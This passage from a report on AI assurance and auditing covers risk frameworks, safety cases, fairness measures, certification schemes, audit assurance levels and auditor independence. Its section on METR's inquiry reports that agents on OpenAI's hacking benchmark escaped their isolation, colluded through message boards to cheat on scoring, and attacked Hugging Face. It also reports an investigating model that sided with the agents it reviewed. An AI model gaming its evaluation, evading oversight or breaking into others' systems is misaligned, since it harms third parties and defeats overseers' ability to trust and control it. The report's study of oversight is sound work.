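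Process requirements can apply from the first day of a project and deal with harms that nobody knows how to measure. But a company can follow the process and still release a bad product. Its staff might hold the review, list "harmful dosage advice" as a risk, rate it "medium", sign the form and ship an assistant that gets one dose in 50 wrong.

The best-known process approach is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It divides the work into four functions. For the medical assistant, they might look like this:

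- **Govern:** the hospital decides who is responsible for the assistant and who can switch it off.
- **Map:** staff work out who will use it, for what, and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** they choose tests for those risks and run them.
- **Manage:** they decide which risks to reduce, accept or avoid, and keep watching after release.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. It can therefore be used for almost any AI system, but two hospitals could both follow it faithfully while one accepts a harmful answer in every 100 and the other accepts one in every 10,000. The ISO/IEC 42001 management standard also concentrates on process. A company can add outcome requirements to either, but has to set the numerical limits itself.

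Laws have a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and under human oversight, among other things. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, tried to connect these duties to checks an assessor could carry out. They grouped the duties under 11 headings, divided those into 48 narrower requirements and attached 66 checks, most of them from existing standards and audit manuals. For example, one part of the robustness duty is resistance to attacks, and the matching check is whether someone has tested the system by attacking it.

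Of the 66 checks, 53 are labelled "controls", such as confirming that logs exist or that someone has defined each person's role. Only 13 are tests, and none of the 66 has a numerical pass mark. Several of the tests are closer to process requirements. For example, an assessor could tick off the robustness check above without asking how many of the attacks succeeded.

Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a system that Scania, the Swedish truck maker, is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. The developers had tested the system with simulated attacks, which satisfies the check, but the mapping does not specify what share of attacks the system must detect. The researchers did not intend to be prescriptive, and a threshold that suits a truck would not suit a hiring tool. European standards bodies are working on more detailed standards. Until someone sets thresholds, two assessors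 could use the same mapping and hold similar systems to very different levels of performance.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines both kinds of evidence. It is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, and it breaks that claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. One for the medical assistant might claim that it is safe enough to answer adult patients' questions about medicines at one hospital, because:

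1. Harmful answers are rare. *Evidence:* one harmful answer in a test of 5,000.
2. The test questions resemble real ones. *Evidence:* the laboratory drew them at random from last month's questions.
3. Staff will notice most of the harmful answers that get through. *Evidence:* in a trial, pharmacists reviewing each day's answers caught 18 of 20 planted errors.
4. The hospital can act quickly. *Evidence:* in a drill, staff switched the assistant off within ten minutes.

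Setting out the steps lets a critic see which one to attack, whereas a bare score of 1 in 5,000 would have hidden the weaknesses. Last month's questions are weak evidence of what would happen in a flu epidemic, and 20 planted errors is a small sample. Pharmacists might also do worse when they don't know that someone is testing them.

The main objection to safety cases is that they invite one-sided evidence, because the writer starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for support. This happened with the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the design flaws behind the fire.

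One remedy is to require the company to include the strongest evidence against its claim, and to pay a separate team to write the case against releasing the product. Kaur also suggests calculating how far each piece of evidence could shift a reasonable person's belief. A case would then be unsound if it claimed more confidence than its evidence could jointly support. But Kaur doubts that this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments. An opposing team seems more practical, provided its members don't answer to the people who want to release the product.

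### Fairness

Some principles resist specification because they could mean several things that conflict. Fairness is the clearest example.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to flag patients who need an urgent scan. Half of the patients in group A are ill, compared with one in ten in group B. The middle column of the table shows the tool with the same error rates in both groups, flagging 80% of ill patients and wrongly flagging 10% of healthy ones. The last column shows the tool adjusted for group B so that a flagged patient is equally likely to be ill in either group.

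| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill patients | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 400 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Healthy but flagged | 50 (10%) | 90 (10%) | 10 (1.1%) |
| Predictive value: share of flagged patients who are ill | 400 of 450 (89%) | 80 of 170 (47%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |

If error rates are equal in both groups, a flagged person has an 89% chance of being ill in group A but a 47% chance in group B. Making the predictive value equal instead means that a healthy person in group A is nine times as likely to be flagged as a healthy person in group B.

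When two groups have different rates of illness, better engineering can shrink this conflict but cannot remove it unless the tool never flags a healthy person. Among the people flagged in a group, the ratio of ill to healthy equals the ratio in the whole group, multiplied by the share of ill people flagged and divided by the share of healthy people flagged. If those two shares are the same in both groups but the rates of illness differ, the predictive values must differ too.

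In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk score was about equally accurate for both groups. The two sides measured fairness differently, and both could be right because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the two groups.

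Choosing between the measures is a value judgement about who should bear the errors, though statistics can show what errors each choice would produce. A doctor deciding whether to trust a flag cares about predictive value, while a healthy patient cares about the chance of an unnecessary scan. A third measure, which Brown proposed for hiring systems, compares the share of each group that a system selects. The tool in the table also fails this measure, because it flags 45% of group A and 17% or 9% of group B.

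A company that picks its measure after seeing the results can therefore often find one it passes. Buscemi and colleagues' mapping allows this because it has assessors verify that "fairness metrics are applied across protected groups" without specifying which metrics. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes that organisations specify which measures take priority and document the conflicts between them. The people affected could then see the choice and argue about it before the test, though it would remain just as contestable.

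### What measurable requirements leave out

The most common objection to this approach is that measuring some things leads people to neglect what they cannot measure. Partnership on AI and Resaro cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, a company could meet a limit on harmful doses by making its assistant refuse every question about medicines. Wu and colleagues estimated the harm such refusals might cause by scoring an imaginary adviser that never recommended anything. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI system in their main comparison.

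That example is easy to fix by counting omissions as well. Using several measures and keeping their scores separate also helps, because a company can't hide a bad result behind a good one. Resaro typically uses about fifteen. When it tested a chatbot that answers citizens' questions about crime statistics in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, it graded the chatbot from A to E on twelve qualities, including accuracy, robustness and security. It gave the results to the interior minister, who decided whether to launch the chatbot.

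But each added measure also becomes a target, and some things will never have a good measure. Testing the system's answers won't show whether patients have stopped seeing their doctors, or whether an engineer was afraid to report a problem. Process requirements can cover some of this, such as requiring the company to interview patients every few months. The decision rule can also make passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for release, so that the medical director may still block a system that met every numerical threshold.

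Defenders of measurement can add that vague principles don't protect the unmeasured things either, as the White House's 2023 commitment on protecting children showed. This is a good argument against keeping a vague principle, but a weaker answer to the worry about resources, because a safety team that spends all its time on fifteen scores has none left to look for other problems. The sensible response is to set aside some of the testing budget for unscored, open-ended investigation.

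## What independent assurance is and the forms it takes

Once a hospital has written a requirement for its medical assistant, someone has to check whether the company meets it. Companies that sell AI already offer their customers several kinds of outside evidence:

| Form | What the assessor examines | Criteria | Who does it | What the reader receives | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
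| Management-system certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) | How a company manages its AI | An international standard | A certification body | A short certificate stating its scope | Three years, with a check each year |
| Accountant's report (SOC 2) | Controls over systems and data | Criteria from the US accountancy profession | An accounting firm | A long report, usually confidential | It covers one date or a past period; buyers usually want a new one each year |
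| Agent certificate (AIUC-1) | The controls and behaviour of an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions | A private standard | An audit firm and the standard's owner | A certificate | One year, with new tests at least every quarter |
| Technical evaluation | What a model or product does in tests | Sometimes none | A laboratory or government institute | A report, or a paragraph in the developer's own report | As long as the tested version stays in use |
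| Government toolkit (AI Verify) | A company's processes and its system's test results | A checklist and a set of tests | The company or an outside tester | A report in a standard format | It describes the system on the day of the test |

### Certifying a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. The organisation must write a policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess risks, monitor its systems and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and suppliers, and the organisation must justify leaving out any that it decides don't apply. A certifier interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation does what the standard and its own procedures require.

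A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), covers what certifiers' auditors must know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. A certifier used to information security might otherwise accept a meaningless bias test because the paperwork was in order. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that ANAB accredited the following May. The earliest certifiers, including Sensiba, were therefore accredited before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

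Interest in the certificate surged in the year to February 2026, according to Manimbo and Sigman (2026) in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, written for Schellman, an audit firm that sells it. Buyers can easily take the certificate to mean more than it does. Suppose the company behind the medical assistant is certified. Its risk assessment lists harmful dosage advice as a danger, and its managers decide to accept one harmful answer in 200. Staff test a new model on 2,000 questions, find eight harmful answers, record that the rate is within the limit and release the model. The certifier later samples this release, finds every step complete and renews the certificate. At the hospital, where patients ask 2,000 questions a day, the assistant gives about eight harmful answers a day, four times the rate the hospital would tolerate.

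Nobody broke the standard, which lets the company decide how much risk to tolerate, and the certifier made no mistake. The hospital was mistaken if it took the certificate as evidence about the assistant's answers.

The certificate still has some value to the hospital. A company that counts harmful answers and records who approved them is better placed to fix the problem than one that never counted. If staff had skipped the test, the certifier might well have noticed.

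### Accountants' reports and agent certificates

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed SOC 2 for companies that handle other organisations' data. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three months to a year.

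Most of these reports stay confidential, but METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has published one about itself. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) contains the auditor's report, management's statement about its controls and a description of METR's testing platform. It covers the design of security controls as of 1 August 2025. A developer considering sharing an unreleased model with METR can learn from it whether the planned protections were suitable, but not whether staff followed them after that date.

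For the medical assistant, a SOC 2 report might show that only authorised staff can read patients' questions, but it would not usually cover how good the answers are. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the changes to cover AI.

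In October 2026 the AICPA also paired SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The partners call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. Schellman sells the two as a single examination.

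*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), describes how an outside auditor and AIUC divide the work. The auditor assesses the controls, and AIUC tests the agent, reviews both sets of results and issues the certificate. For example, if an agent might pay refunds it has no authority to pay, the auditor would look at which payment tools it can use, the limits on each transaction and the records of what it did. A tester would then try to get it to pay an unauthorised refund.

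Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, announced in May that it had earned the certificate. It said the testing involved thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least quarterly. Fieldguide already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Together, the three documents give a customer evidence about how the company manages AI, how it controls data and how its agents behave under attack. The customer would still have to find out how often the agents make mistakes on its own clients' records. AIUC similarly argues that a supplier's certificates do not show that a bank has configured the product properly.

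AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests and issues the certificate, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 the standards bodies leave auditing and certification to others. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in selling assurance and warns that relying on a few providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's scenarios all miss the same attack, every agent it has certified could be vulnerable to it.

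### Laboratories, government institutes and toolkits

A technical evaluation comes closest to what the hospital wants to know, because the evaluator tests the system itself. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

An evaluation may produce only a measurement, with no limit to judge it against, and readers often don't see the full results. Developers usually publish a "system card" describing a new model, but Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods.

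Singapore's AI Verify is a government-backed toolkit that organisations can use to assess their own systems. For older kinds of AI model, AI Verify Foundation offers a process checklist, three technical tests and a standard report. The tests cover fairness, robustness and whether people can explain the model's results. For applications built on language models, the toolkit provides benchmarks and automated red teaming. A shared format makes it easier to compare products. But when a company assesses its own system, the report is still a first-party check, despite the toolkit's government backing.

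### Frontier AI auditing

None of these forms covers everything that could go wrong at a company building the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues propose one that would, which they call frontier AI auditing. A third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" would rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that could be paid to carry them out, including METR and AIUC.

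The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. The team compared this list with 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that it covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is a useful check, though leaving out the other incidents makes it easier to pass.

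The auditor would examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and describe four ways to make it. At the company behind the medical assistant, they might look like this:

- **Portfolio blindness:** the auditor tests the public assistant, while staff use a more powerful internal version without filters.
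- **Configuration drift:** the company loosens a filter after the test.
- **Safe parts, unsafe whole:** the model refuses to plan an overdose in one conversation, but a user gets the plan in pieces from several.
- **Boundary mismatch:** the public website is secure, but a thief can copy the model's weights from a research server.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

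| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Intentional concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
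| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the internals of key systems; test logs; safety cases; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
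| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; physical inspections at short notice; several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude after three weeks that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", a negative statement like the one accountants give in limited assurance. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its rules for releasing the model. An AAL-3 auditor would see every major training run as it happened. AAL-4 would be for readers who assume the company is trying to cheat. It could, for example, let the United States and China verify each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

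Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend that the most advanced developers aim for AAL-2 in the near term. This group could be defined as companies that, in the past year, have produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They were much less sure about AAL-3 and AAL-4, which they thought might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively if serious investment began soon. The cost estimates are also very uncertain.

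An assurance level such as AAL-3 describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which could be that the company's safeguards are inadequate. A developer that advertised its level without giving the conclusion would mislead its customers. The scale also combines how deeply an auditor looks, how much of the company the audit covers and how much the auditor trusts the company. An audit that spent a year examining a single model with full access would not clearly fit any level. Anyone relying on an audit would therefore need to know its scope as well as its level.

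Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and tested models without looking at how companies managed risk. They usually worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and few published detailed descriptions of the threats they were testing for. Companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators reassess them. Taking part was voluntary, and evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

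The best existing work, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues accept that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under the auditing standards of some other fields.

### A prototype tried on two systems

Most organisations that use AI are not frontier developers and could not pay $300,000 for an assessment. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a method that outside assessors could use in ordinary companies and public agencies. They set five requirements for it:

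1. It examines both how people built the system and what resulted.
2. It covers every stage, from the first idea to monitoring after release, and everyone involved, including the people the system affects.
3. It gives assessors clear instructions.
4. It produces concrete recommendations.
5. There is evidence that it is usable and effective.

The last requirement responds to earlier research by some of the same team, which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no such evidence.

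The prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions, a grading guide and a report template. The assessor interviews people in each role and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses the guide to grade each aspect of the project from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest rating, for inadequate access, resembles an accountant's disclaimer.

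Two of the researchers tried the method on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They also asked two experts from large financial companies to judge the method.

The interviews about the tagging tool turned up problems that an accuracy test might well have missed. Leaders had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. Its developers had not adequately consulted the people meant to use it, and one of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". The firm had abandoned the tool before the assessment. At the housing agency, an employee who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people seeking homes but had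 no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on it, and some knowledge was lost when they left. Kim and colleagues concluded that outside assessment may be most valuable early, while a bad idea is still easy to drop.

Both experts thought professionals could use the method easily, but one housing employee struggled with the questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all. The researchers did not interview any of those people.

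The trial's results for the interviews are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they did not test how well the method assesses outcomes. They had also designed the method themselves, and they revised it after the first case. Nobody has yet checked whether organisations that follow the method's recommendations end up with better systems. Kim and colleagues also count an assessor as third-party if they are outside the team that builds and deploys the system, so a company's internal auditors might qualify.

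### How developers see outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the developers' view. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 as an industry body for AI safety. It gives outside assessors three possible functions:

- **Confirmation:** the assessor checks the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing their design or following the argument from the evidence to the release decision.
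- **Robustness:** the assessor tests the model with different methods, or attacks its safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** the assessor lends the developer skills or staff. For example, a biosecurity specialist might help design a test.

Confirmation can reveal simple mistakes, such as a biased scoring method or a result that changes when someone rewords the prompt slightly. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, but a model close to one might also need robustness testing.

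The Forum holds that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Internal teams know their systems best, few outsiders have the necessary skills, and sharing sensitive information creates security risks. The Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the information they need.

Brundage and colleagues welcome the Forum's work on best practices but want auditors to have much more freedom. In their proposal, auditors can define their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's chosen methods, and can widen an audit when they find something worrying. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can answer biology exam questions and concludes that it could not help make a weapon. An assessor who only repeats the exam will get the same reassuring score. One who reviews the test's design may object that exams don't measure laboratory skills,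 but would still need permission to run a better test.

This criticism applies mainly to confirmation, since robustness testing already lets assessors use their own methods. But under the Forum's approach, developers decide which function they want, when they want it, and how deep the assessment goes. Supplementation is consulting rather than assurance. "Outside experts tested our model" could describe any of the three functions, so it helps to ask who chose the tests and whether the experts reached their own conclusion.

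### Why findings expire

A finding applies to a particular system in a particular use. Suppose the medical assistant passes its test of 5,000 questions, and then one of these things changes:

- **The model.** The company switches to a newer one, so the 5,000 answers came from a model that patients no longer use.
- **The tools.** The company connects the assistant to a pharmacy so that it can order repeat prescriptions. Its answers may be as good as before, but nobody has tested its orders.
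- **The use.** The hospital opens the assistant to children. The software is the same, but a safe dose for an adult may harm a child.

A finding can also go out of date even if the company changes nothing, for example when attackers discover a new trick. AIUC's list of reasons to reassess a system includes new threats and serious incidents, as well as changes to the system's instructions, permissions, data sources and human oversight. AIUC generally prefers to retest only what a change affects, provided the organisation can show that the rest is unaffected. The pharmacy connection might only require testing the orders, whereas a new model would probably require asking all 5,000 questions again.

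Annual assessment is the simplest arrangement, and it gives an auditor time to read records and interview staff. But if a company updates its assistant every two weeks, an annual test covers one of the 26 versions released each year, and quarterly tests cover four. A fault that appears at a random time will exist for six months on average before the next annual test, or about six weeks before the next quarterly one.

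Event-triggered assessment ties the check to a release, a major training run or an incident. This puts the effort where the risk changes, but someone has to decide which changes are big enough to trigger an assessment. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this for AI. A company in a hurry has a reason to call an update minor, and several minor updates can add up to a major change.

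Continuous assurance uses automated tests and monitoring to catch changes within hours or days. It works only for things a program can measure, and small daily tests give weak evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, 200 harmless answers in one day support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 15 such days, and pooling their results makes sense only if the system stayed the same throughout.

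Brundage and colleagues would set the timing of checks by how fast each thing changes. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor the system's settings and behaviour continuously. Each certificate would name the model version and safety settings it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if either changed materially. AIUC-1, with its annual audit and quarterly tests, is a step in this direction. A three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reasonably stay valid through dozens of model versions because it covers how the company manages its models, which usually changes more slowly.

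## What makes an outside auditor's finding credible

An up-to-date finding can still be wrong, and a hospital that buys the medical assistant can't repeat the auditor's work, so it has to decide whether to trust the auditor. Four things matter most: the auditor should gain nothing from a favourable result (independence), see the relevant evidence (access), understand it (competence) and be free to report it (freedom to publish). Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, an expert with full access may still soften a report to keep a client, and an honest auditor who has seen only a demonstration has little evidence to report.

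### Independence

In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the bill and receives the report. A strict auditor therefore risks losing the client to a more lenient one. If companies shop around, lenient firms will take business from strict ones, which can distort the results even if every auditor is sincere.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions on three visits a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about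 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 of these for the new system and left 240 under the old one for comparison. Over two years, the new system changed four things:

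- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges that could not compete for these audits repeated a random fifth of the measurements, unannounced and typically about ten days later.
- **Accuracy bonus.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

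Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors wrongly reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
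| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where it didn't have to please a client, so the difference is hard to blame on a few dishonest firms. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

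The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Back-checks alone would do little if plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient, and higher pay alone would not stop a plant from paying the auditor something extra.

Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. In 2002 the US Congress created a non-profit regulator that decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their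 audit clients, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had also called for companies to change auditors regularly, which Congress did not require. Gujarat already had a similar rule, but it had not been enough to resolve the conflict of interest.

### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

AI developers also choose their outside assessors. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that claims about AI safety rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. This overlooks tests by government institutes but fairly describes the private market. The Federation wants a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding.

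Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, similar to the central pool in Gujarat. The fund would solve only part of the problem if developers could still choose which assessor it paid. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would get the fund started, so the fund's independence would depend heavily on who ran it afterwards.

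Back-checks should work well for tests with a definite answer. A second pair of doctors could re-mark 1,000 of the medical assistant's 5,000 answers, and the first pair would not know which ones. Back-checks would work less well for a judgement such as "this model is unlikely to sabotage its developer", on which two honest teams could disagree.

Randomly assigning auditors is harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all certified to do the same job. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and their skills differ. A developer would also have to share its secrets with an assessor it had not chosen.

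The study shows that certification, the threat of losing it and compulsory rotation can all fail while the client still controls the contract. It does not show that AI assessors falsify results, and no comparable experiment has tested them.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 led to the most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far. OpenAI had been testing thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Mistakes in the benchmark made some agents' tasks impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and began working together on ways to cheat. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark would score their answers.

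OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its findings and terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was on contract to it from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

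There is a good case for calling the inquiry independent, because METR took no payment and the investigators neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor vouched for it. They also pressed for better evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board.

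The investigators then checked whether their records covered enough of the activity. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this, they concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check would have made it hard for a company to steer the inquiry by handing over a flattering selection of records.

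The first argument against the finding's credibility is the investigation's limited scope. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training or whether the company's planned fixes would work. A hospital deciding whether to trust OpenAI would probably want to know about the safeguards first. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and that they went on compromising the company's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

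OpenAI also provided the team with free credits for running its models, of which the team used about $400,000. METR could not pay salaries with the credits, and any investigator would have needed some help from the company. But METR would have struggled to do the work without the credits, and OpenAI controlled how fast the team could use them. OpenAI raised the limit tenfold between the first visit and the third, which sped up the analysis, but it could just as easily have lowered the limit and slowed the work.

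The analysis relied on a model that was involved in the attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a model from the same family, but according to METR, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. Almost all the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's plainly deceptive act was deceptive. They never caught Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the researchers themselves warned that this reliance could weaken the investigation. Using another company's model would have avoided that particular conflict,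 but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. The Board has legal powers to obtain evidence, whereas METR needed an invitation to investigate.

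The three investigators reached their answers independently, but the questions were not set independently. Their account of the agents' behaviour deserves considerable weight, especially where they checked Sol's work by hand. It provides no assurance about OpenAI's safeguards, and the investigators did not claim that it did.

### Access

An auditor can see a model at several depths. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguished black-box access, in which the auditor can only send questions and read answers, from white-box access to the model's internal workings. They also described "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. Interviews with staff make a useful fourth kind. For the medical assistant, each would reveal something different:

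| Access | What the auditor might find | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The assistant gives a harmful dose in 3 of 5,000 answers | The model had seen many of the test questions in training |
| Model internals | After slight retraining, a copy of the model readily explains how to hide an overdose, so the knowledge was there behind the refusals | The company already knew this |
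| Records | An internal test, which the company never published, found three times as many harmful answers | Why the company dropped the test |
| Staff | An engineer explains that managers stopped the test to meet a launch date | Anything the staff don't know or won't say |

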